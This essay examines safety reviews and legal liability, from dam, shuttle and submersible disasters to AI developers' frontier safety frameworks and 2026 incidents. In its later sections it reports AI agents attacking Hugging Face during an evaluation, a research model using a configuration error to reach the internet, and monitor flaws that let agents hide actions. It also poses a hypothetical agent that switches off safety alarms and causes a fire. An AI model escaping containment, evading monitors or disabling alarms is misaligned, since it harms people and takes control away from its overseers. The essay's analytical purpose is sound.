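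Vale's report warned of the danger but was still far too reassuring. It put the chance of a collapse at 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 1 in 15,000 for the four months between the report's completion and the actual collapse. Vale may have been extremely unlucky, but the real risk was probably much higher.

In September 2019 Brazilian federal police proposed charges against Vale, TÜV SÜD and 13 of their employees, according to the BBC's *Brazil dam disaster firms to face criminal charges* (2019). State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, and the case later moved to the federal courts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Safety Business* reports that relatives of the victims and two human rights groups also filed complaints in Munich against TÜV SÜD and one of its employees. In 2021 Vale agreed to pay about $7 billion in compensation.

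### Columbia and Deepwater Horizon

Two other American disasters show the difference between a wrong model and a review written to satisfy a requirement. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. In 2010 gas from a BP well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

| | Columbia, seven deaths | Deepwater Horizon, 11 deaths |
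|---|---|---|
| Review | Engineers' analysis of the foam strike, made while the shuttle was in orbit | BP's oil spill response plan |
| Claim | The damage did not endanger the crew | BP could deal with nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day |
| Weakness | The formula came from tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller | The plan covered walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and named a dead scientist as an expert to call |
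| Available warning | Film of the strike; engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit | Abnormal pressure in the well that evening |
| Effect | Managers treated the question as closed | Regulators approved the plan, and BP could drill |
| Blame | The inquiry blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam; nobody faced charges | BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter; prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against two supervisors |

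BP's plan covered what would happen after a blowout, so a better one would have reduced the damage but would not have saved the 11 workers who died. The Columbia engineers were less confident than their managers. They knew they were using the formula far outside its tested range and noted this on a slide, but in small print under a reassuring title. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) counted 12 parallels between the causes of the Nimrod and Columbia accidents, including "PowerPoint engineering".

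### Titan: no outside review

The American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in its submersible Titan, which imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board. Operators of such vessels usually have an independent classification society check the design and construction. OceanGate declined, arguing publicly that outside checks would slow innovation. It said that sensors on the carbon-fibre hull would warn of any failure.

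In a report published in August 2025, the US Coast Guard blamed the loss of OceanGate's Titan submersible on inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. OceanGate's director of marine operations listed serious safety concerns in 2018, and the company fired him. After a loud bang on a dive in July 2022, the sensors recorded a change in the hull. OceanGate did not investigate properly and kept using the hull. The Coast Guard found that the chief executive, Stockton Rush, had been negligent, and said it would have recommended a criminal referral if he had not died on board.

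In the other cases, critics of formal review can point to a certificate that gave people false confidence. Titan had no certificate, and its passengers were no safer without one. An outside inspector could have asked for full-sized hulls to be tested to destruction, and would have had no reason to dismiss the 2022 data to protect that summer's business. This advantage depends on independence, and although TÜV SÜD was also an outside reviewer, Vale was paying it.

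### Evidence of blame avoidance

The inquiries contain little direct evidence that anyone wrote a review to escape blame. Money, schedules and complacency appear much more often.

Complacency is the best explanation for the Nimrod safety case. People who seriously feared an inquiry would hardly have signed a file without reading it. BAE did hide the number of open hazards, but this mainly protected it from an unhappy customer. BP's plan likewise got the company through a regulatory step. Nothing in the Columbia inquiry suggests that the engineers were trying to protect themselves.

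Boeing had a commercial motive for not describing MCAS as a new function. Minutes from 2013 show its employees noting that doing so might mean more certification work and pilot training. The assumption that pilots would respond correctly became useful for deflecting blame only after the crashes, when the chief executive said that in some cases crews had not completely followed the procedures.

The evidence from Challenger is ambiguous about whether managers used formal procedures to avoid blame. Hardy and Mulloy both asked for Thiokol's new recommendation in writing, which would help protect them if something went wrong. But contractors always certified readiness in writing, so the two may have been following the usual rules. The clearest mention of blame that night came from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who treated the prospect of answering for the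 decision as a reason to delay. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the tested range.

The Brumadinho dam collapse is the case that comes closest to someone choosing an option they privately thought was worse. Brazilian prosecutors released a May 2018 email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote that, strictly, the company could not sign the dam's stability declaration if the dam fell below the minimum safety factor. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. However, the pressure he described came from a client, and signing exposed TÜV SÜD to more blame if the dam collapsed. The declaration protected Vale, which cited it after the disaster. TÜV SÜD could cite the recommendations in its report.

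OceanGate's customers signed waivers that repeatedly mentioned the risk of death. The waiver is the only document in these cases whose main purpose was clearly to protect the company, and it contained no review of the hull.

These inquiries may understate the motive. Their witnesses often had lawyers and were protecting their careers, and the investigators usually asked what people knew and did, not why they kept a record.

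### Accidents that did not happen

A review that prevents an accident does not lead to an inquiry. Suppose that 1,000 projects each go through a formal review, and 50 of them have a fatal flaw. If the reviews catch 40 of the flaws, there will be ten disasters, and all ten inquiries will find that the review failed. If the reviews catch none, there will be 50 inquiries with the same finding. Someone who read only the inquiry reports could not tell a system that catches most flaws from one that catches none. Participants in the teleconference before the Challenger launch made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged seals.

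Several kinds of data help, although none is complete:

- **Recorded objections.** In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because of the risk from foam. The administrator overruled them, and Discovery flew safely. This does not show that they were wrong. If the chance of a disaster had been 1 in 50, the flight would still have ended safely 98 percent of the time. A long list of such objections, with the result of each flight, would show whether the objectors could recognize the riskier launches.
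- **Refusals to certify.** In February 2019, two weeks after the Brumadinho collapse and days after police had arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers, another firm refused to certify a Vale dam near the town of Barão de Cocais. The authorities moved several hundred people out, and the dam did not collapse. By April, the mining agency had stopped operations at more than 50 dams that lacked a valid declaration. Certifiers had learned that their methods could overstate stability, and also that they could go to prison, so these refusals could reflect either better judgment or self-protection.
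- **Near misses.** Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed events at reactors that could have led to damage to the core, and estimated how close each came. This shows which safeguards worked as well as which failed. It does not cover a flaw that reviewers removed on paper before anyone built the reactor.
- **Comparisons with and without review.** Industry experts say that nobody has died in a classed passenger submersible in about 50 years. This supports outside review, but cautious operators are also more likely to ask for it. In the North Sea, Britain's regulator began collecting reports of oil and gas leaks in 1992, about when safety cases became compulsory, so there are no good figures from before the change.

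A regulator could get better evidence of how well reviews work by planting known flaws in a sample of safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security services run a similar test when they send staff through checkpoints with fake weapons. The Nimrod's reviewers would probably have missed a planted flaw. The test would be fair to careful reviewers whose projects never fail, because they could show the value of their work without an accident.

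## What AI developers' risk documents do in law

Companies that build the most capable AI models write formal risk reviews too, and publish many of them. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from these models. A system card is released with a model and describes the model's evaluations and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess how dangerous their current models are.

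AI developers began writing risk documents voluntarily, but some governments now require them. In court, the same document can help a developer show that it was careful or help an injured person show that the developer knew of the danger.

### Rules that require the documents

California's law SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10^26 calculations to train a model, and places stricter duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the law for AI companies' staff. The larger developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outsiders and protect their models from theft. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The law also requires a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, with each new model.

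| Rule | What it adds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A binding published framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk management, independent outside evaluators and incident reports within 2 to 15 days, for developers that sign the code | Enforcement due from August 2026 |
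| New York's RAISE Act | A more detailed framework than California's; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in the bill SB 315. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

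The European code is also voluntary, although the EU AI Act is not. Developers that refuse to sign the code, such as Meta, must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. Kodama and Chen note that these developers may also receive more requests for information. Signing therefore works as a mild safe harbor, because it reduces the questions a developer must answer but does not excuse it from the law.

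Developers have a reason to promise less when their frameworks are binding. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken its framework, but a company that runs four after promising only "appropriate testing" may have complied. Intelligence analysts who fear blame have a similar reason to write estimates that no event can prove wrong. California law limits this by listing the topics a framework must cover and by penalizing false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who report that their company is ignoring its framework, which makes it riskier for a company to adopt procedures it doesn't follow.

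### How California's audit law lost its shield

A developer would gain more from careful paperwork if it protected the company in lawsuits. California considered giving developers this protection in SB 813, but the legislature weakened the protection considerably before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit over harm from a certified or audited model |
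|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but the injured person can prove otherwise |
| January 2026 | The legislature's summary no longer mentions a presumption |
| September 2026, as signed | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim |

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. The law firm Pillsbury called the resulting protection a "certification shield". Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The state's Chamber of Commerce and an association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

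The committee objected in its analysis that immunity makes people less careful and leaves the injured to bear losses they did not cause. In the blame model, the same worry applies to a record that removes all the blame for an error. The certifiers would have had more reason to be careful, since the attorney general could withdraw their status if a model they had certified caused significant harm, but they would have audited their own independence from the industry.

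The committee approved the bill 10–0 on 29 April 2025. By 1 May the defence had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The January 2026 version, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), replaced the certifiers with a state commission and "independent verification organizations". The legislature later dropped the commission and assigned an existing agency to choose these organizations, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

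Suppose an auditor approves a model, but an internal email shows that the developer knew of a danger the auditor missed. Under the March 2025 draft, the email would have mattered only if it helped prove intentional misconduct. Under the May draft, an injured person could have used it to overcome the presumption of reasonable care. Under the final law, a jury can weigh the audit and the email together.

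A law firm's note on Mondaq says the exact meaning of the final wording is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Defendants can usually tell a jury about their precautions anyway, so the clause may do little more than stop a court from dismissing an audit as irrelevant or treating it as decisive.

An audit can also be used against the developer that pays for it. Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, it allows only registered auditors to perform the audits it covers and bars them from evaluating their own earlier work. Auditors must describe any deficiencies and how to fix them in their reports, and must keep the reports for at least ten years. If a developer ignores a listed deficiency and someone is hurt, the report is dated evidence that the company knew about it.

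Audits are voluntary, but BSA, a software industry group, warned that SB 813 could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated verifier even where other checks would suit them better. That expectation could matter in court. If most careful developers buy audits, an injured person can ask why the defendant did not, much as the tug owners had to answer for sailing without radios.

### Proposals for and against protection

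The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, would require outside assessment of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed verifier would assess each developer at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to reply in writing, and the verifier would then give a signed opinion on whether the reply was adequate. The developer would also have to publish the assessment, with redactions.

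The bill gives developers no immunity from lawsuits, but it almost completely protects verifiers. Someone injured by an assessed model in a catastrophe could sue the model's verifier only for wilful misconduct, which a verifier that had followed its legal obligations could not have committed.

A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make that correction. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report every problem they could think of. The developer would then have to answer a long list of warnings in writing, and the serious ones might be hard to find among the trivial ones. The bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests but does not stop injured people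 from using them in court.

The bill also defines acceptable safety differently from negligence law. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected losses, and a $1 million safeguard would halve those losses. The model meets the bill's test without the safeguard, but omitting it is negligent under Judge Hand's formula. Both tests could apply to the same developer, because the bill would block new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports while leaving generally applicable laws in place. It might preempt much of SB 53, but it would still allow ordinary negligence suits.

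The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It rejects safe harbors, so complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. Courts would consider whether the developer had tested the model properly, including whether it had documented any decision to release it despite known risks.

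Developers would have to keep these records for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case, as the Delaware judge did with Boeing's missing board records. This makes it riskier to avoid writing things down, but an honest record is still risky, because the jury would see a note that the company released a model despite a known danger.

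### The case for writing more

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough records of testing and decisions are already in developers' interest, because they reduce legal exposure while making AI safer. They reason that in American negligence cases, voluntary standards such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST can be evidence of reasonable care, even though no law requires anyone to follow them. A developer that can show it met the standard therefore has a better defence.

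Their evidence comes from other industries. For nuclear power, they cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company governs itself can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. In aviation, detailed records of how software was developed let regulators check it. In health care, a court without such records may be unable to tell whether a doctor or an AI tool caused an injury. A developer whose system worked properly would benefit from being able to prove it.

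These comparisons support a weaker conclusion than the one Kierans and colleagues draw. People's opinions about what would reduce liability don't show who won lawsuits. American nuclear operators also benefit from a law that caps their total liability for an accident, and good records alone would not give an AI developer such a cap. Kierans and colleagues propose one for developers that earn a federal safety certificate. Unlike the immunity in the first draft of SB 813, a cap would leave a certified developer liable for smaller accidents, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

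They also accept that a developer's risk documents can work against it. NIST suggests that companies have a plan to halt the development or release of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues thought in 2025 that many developers lacked one. If a company warns of catastrophe and commits itself to NIST's standards but has no such plan, its own statements may be evidence that it was negligent.

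In Europe, developers' records are more useful to regulators than to injured people. Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office access to developers' internal documents. A separate directive would have helped people harmed by high-risk AI systems obtain evidence, but the EU abandoned it in 2025.

### Developers' own warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks for a court order against the companies, not compensation. The groups want to block the companies from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. About a month earlier, the press reported that state attorneys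 general had sued OpenAI.

The nonprofits describe incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on an outside platform. They then quote the companies to show that they knew of the danger:

- Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.
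- Google DeepMind published a paper which said that AI matching human intelligence could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".
- Anthropic told investors in an amended filing of 10 November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and the companies had not responded when CBS News reported the suit. The quotations vary in value as evidence. A remark about the end of the world shows that an executive worried about AI, but it is weak evidence that a particular model was likely to cause a particular injury. A system card that describes a model breaking out of its test environment would be much stronger evidence in a suit over that behaviour.

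A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if it hides them, so it cannot stop warning people. The same sentence in the investor filing may protect Anthropic from lawsuits by its shareholders and help someone suing it over an accident.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in their Axios column *Behind the Curtain* that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They predict that company lawyers will push for less candour. The interviews with data breach investigators show that lawyers have done so in that field. Public duties such as SB 53's make it harder to leave a risk out, though lawyers can still make the wording vaguer. VandeHei and Allen say the companies will probably reply that they spoke about the dangers often and worked to reduce them. The strength of that reply depends on what each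 company did after it wrote the warning.

### The same fire with three different files

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs factory equipment. When a safety alarm interrupts its work, the agent sometimes switches the alarm off. In one factory this lets a fire spread, injuring ten workers and causing $40 million in losses.

A $100,000 test before the release would have revealed the problem. The chance of such a fire was 5 percent, and a $500,000 safeguard would have reduced it to 1 percent, cutting the expected loss from $2 million to $400,000. Under Judge Hand's formula, omitting the safeguard was negligent because the safeguard would have cost less than the $1.6 million reduction in expected loss.

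**The developer recorded the risk and added the safeguard.** It should win if no further precaution was worth its cost. For example, spending $1 million on human supervisors would have halved the remaining risk but saved only $200,000. The test results show what the developer knew and how it responded. Hindsight could still lead jurors to think the 1 percent estimate was too optimistic.

**The developer recorded the risk and went ahead without the safeguard.** It should lose, because its own file proves that it foresaw the danger and knew of an affordable precaution. The safeguard would have prevented about four in five such fires, so the injured workers can show that it would probably have prevented this one. The jury might add punitive damages, as a jury did against Ford. If the safeguard had cost $3 million, the developer would have been excused under the formula, though a jury might still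 have found against it.

A developer that never ran the test should also lose, because it is judged by what a reasonable developer would have known. The test and safeguard together would have cost $600,000, much less than they would have saved. But the workers have to prove, without an internal memo as evidence, that a reasonable developer would have run this test and that it would have revealed the problem. Other developers' system cards could provide some of the missing evidence. If two rivals had published tests in which agents switched off alarms, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have thought of the risk.

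A developer can profit from not testing for a risk, because a case against it is then harder to prove than if it had known. Suppose that, after a fire, the developer has a 10 percent chance of paying the full $40 million if it added the safeguard, a 90 percent chance if it knew of the risk and went ahead without it, and a 25 percent chance if it never tested.

| What the developer did | Spent beforehand | Expected payout | Total |
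|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and added the safeguard | $600,000 | $40,000 | $640,000 |
| Tested and went ahead | $100,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Never tested | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

On these invented figures, a developer that cares only about money does not test. Testing and adding the safeguard becomes the cheapest choice once a developer that skips testing has more than a 32 percent chance of having to pay. The model bill's rule on missing records and rivals' published system cards would both raise that chance. Lost customers would also make a fire more expensive than the table assumes.

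The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 would not require the developer to assess the risk of a fire that injures ten people, because both count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer that knew of the risk and went ahead could also gain the most from a legal shield. Under the March 2025 draft of SB 813, a certificate would have saved the developer that added the safeguard about $40,000 in expected payouts. The same certificate would have saved the developer that went ahead $1.8 million, if it could have obtained one and the workers could not prove intentional misconduct.

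## Whether AI developers' risk reviews have changed decisions

A developer that finds a danger in its model can add a safeguard, hold the model back or release it anyway. Its risk review makes people safer only if it influences that choice. It is more likely to do so under four conditions:

- The developer sets its thresholds before it tests the model. A company that sets them afterwards can choose ones the model passes.
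- The review can stop or change a release, or the training that comes before it.
- People the developer does not control can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.
- The developer makes claims that others can later compare with what happened.

A review that met none of these conditions could still reduce the blame on the company after an accident, just as an undated matrix might reduce the blame on an analyst.

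### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Their ideal framework pairs each warning sign with a required safeguard. For example, a company might promise a certain level of protection against theft once its model can complete a given share of hacking tasks, and promise to pause development until it has that protection.

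Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best competitor on each criterion would score 51 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, or who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
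| Analysing risks, including setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |

Thresholds are a weakness across the industry, since even a company that combined the best practices would score only 28 percent on risk analysis. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Most companies say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

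The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that scoring involves judgment. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos, and it compares a young industry with others that have had decades of practice. That difference in experience is less of a problem for the 51 percent figure, because at least one AI company has already made each of the commitments behind it.

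The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the leadership's agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to its release decisions.

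The institute's campaigning affects the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organized and which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company with excellent risk reviews would lose marks for refusing to sign. Both audits rank Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent, because the index grades frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues used.

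### OpenAI's pauses and restricted releases

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how some employees had used a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI stopped access. It restored limited access after building new tests from the failures and adding monitoring. OpenAI sees this as a reason to introduce models gradually. The incident also means that the earlier review had approved a model with undetected faults.

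OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, according to its August report on the incident, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack happened during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face had disclosed it four days earlier, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

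The reviews had failed in two ways. OpenAI had relied on a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to contain the agents. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company writes that the incident showed it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its monitoring had also concentrated on employees' use of models and on major training runs, which OpenAI had considered the riskiest work, but the harm came from running an evaluation, a test of whether a model is dangerous.

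In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links these steps to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules.

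OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that a threshold fixed in advance can change a decision. OpenAI published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers very large harms such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, in April 2025. More than a year later, it determined that Astra might be at the framework's Critical level. It then required its strictest security for all work on the model and paused many workloads until staff could move them to safer systems.

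OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. It limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began rolling out a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The threshold therefore changed both the product and how OpenAI worked on it, but it did not stop the release.

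On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In the same period it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November the company cited Astra as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

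Most of these decisions came after something had gone wrong. Formal tests seem to have prompted only two, the limits on Astra and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, and only the first clearly depended on a published threshold. OpenAI says it now demands stronger evidence throughout training, and that this slows its releases but gives it more confidence in them. A sceptic would answer that the company became cautious only after its agents had attacked someone in public.

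If OpenAI had wanted only a good defence against blame, it could have written a longer system card and released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. Holding back a finished model costs money, so it is stronger evidence of a working review than any document. But another incident so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI. Its managers, like the engineers who refused to certify dams after Brumadinho, had reasons to protect themselves as well as the public. Holding back a profitable model after a year without a scandal would be better evidence that OpenAI's reviews work.

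### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

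*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes how AI researchers have adapted safety cases so far. OpenAI's proposal extends safety cases to models not yet deployed. This makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, since a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it.

Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that AI safety cases typically use: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm. OpenAI could not make the first argument for a model at the Critical level for hacking. It also writes that during training it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend. A safety case for training such a model therefore depends mainly on safeguards.

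The table sketches part of such a case from public statements. It is not OpenAI's own document.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet | In tests, its own agents found ways to reach it, which OpenAI then tried to close |
| Monitors would notice an attempt | The tests found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from the monitors | METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions |
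| OpenAI has repaired the flaws | OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards | METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood published their findings on 22 October. The findings come from a pilot review earlier in 2026, so they may describe weaknesses that the September overhaul removed.

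OpenAI's tests are a clear improvement on the Nimrod safety case because its agents tried to break the safeguards instead of collecting evidence that they worked. However, the company itself designed the tests, judged the results and decided to resume training on 1 October. It published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, so the public could not question the argument until three weeks after the decision.

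By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Stelling and colleagues criticize this sort of wording, which does not commit the company to putting any particular decision before either body.

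### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would be less able to do safety research. The new policy relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

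A pause by Anthropic alone could increase the danger if a less careful company took over its customers and researchers. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if each waits for the others, none will pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause alone, in some cases citing competitors. It wants Anthropic to restore its pledge.

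The change also weakens any threshold that depended on the pledge. A company that can withdraw a promise before it has to keep it is not really bound by it. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment unless companies explain their changes. Anthropic did explain its change, so critics can at least dispute its reasons. It may also have preferred dropping the promise openly to breaking it later, although California's fines for breaking a framework would hardly matter to Anthropic.

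Anthropic still restricted a model that year. According to the Future of Life Institute, its Mythos system found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and the public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Anthropic's review had allowed that release, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. The order does not prove that the review was wrong, since officials may have worried about who could use the model rather than how well its safeguards worked.

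### An evaluator inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR would have access to its systems similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

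The terms for publishing depend on the evaluator's level of access:

| Level | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | The evaluator can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

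SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that the agreement followed concerns that AI companies could influence outside reviews by restricting publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

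METR does not accept payment for this kind of work, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. But Anthropic chose METR and can choose a different reviewer next time. METR also introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so it is not a complete outsider to the system it reviews.

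METR's earlier reviews had at least some effect on the documents. In May 2026, METR published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to change the public report to match the updated version (METR 2026). This is evidence that an outside reviewer can get a developer to change a risk report, but not that it can get one to change a release.

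### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

On 5 November METR published the results of a separate project, begun before the October agreement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

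Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgment more than METR would like. A year earlier, METR (2025) had found the redactions in another Anthropic report justified on balance.

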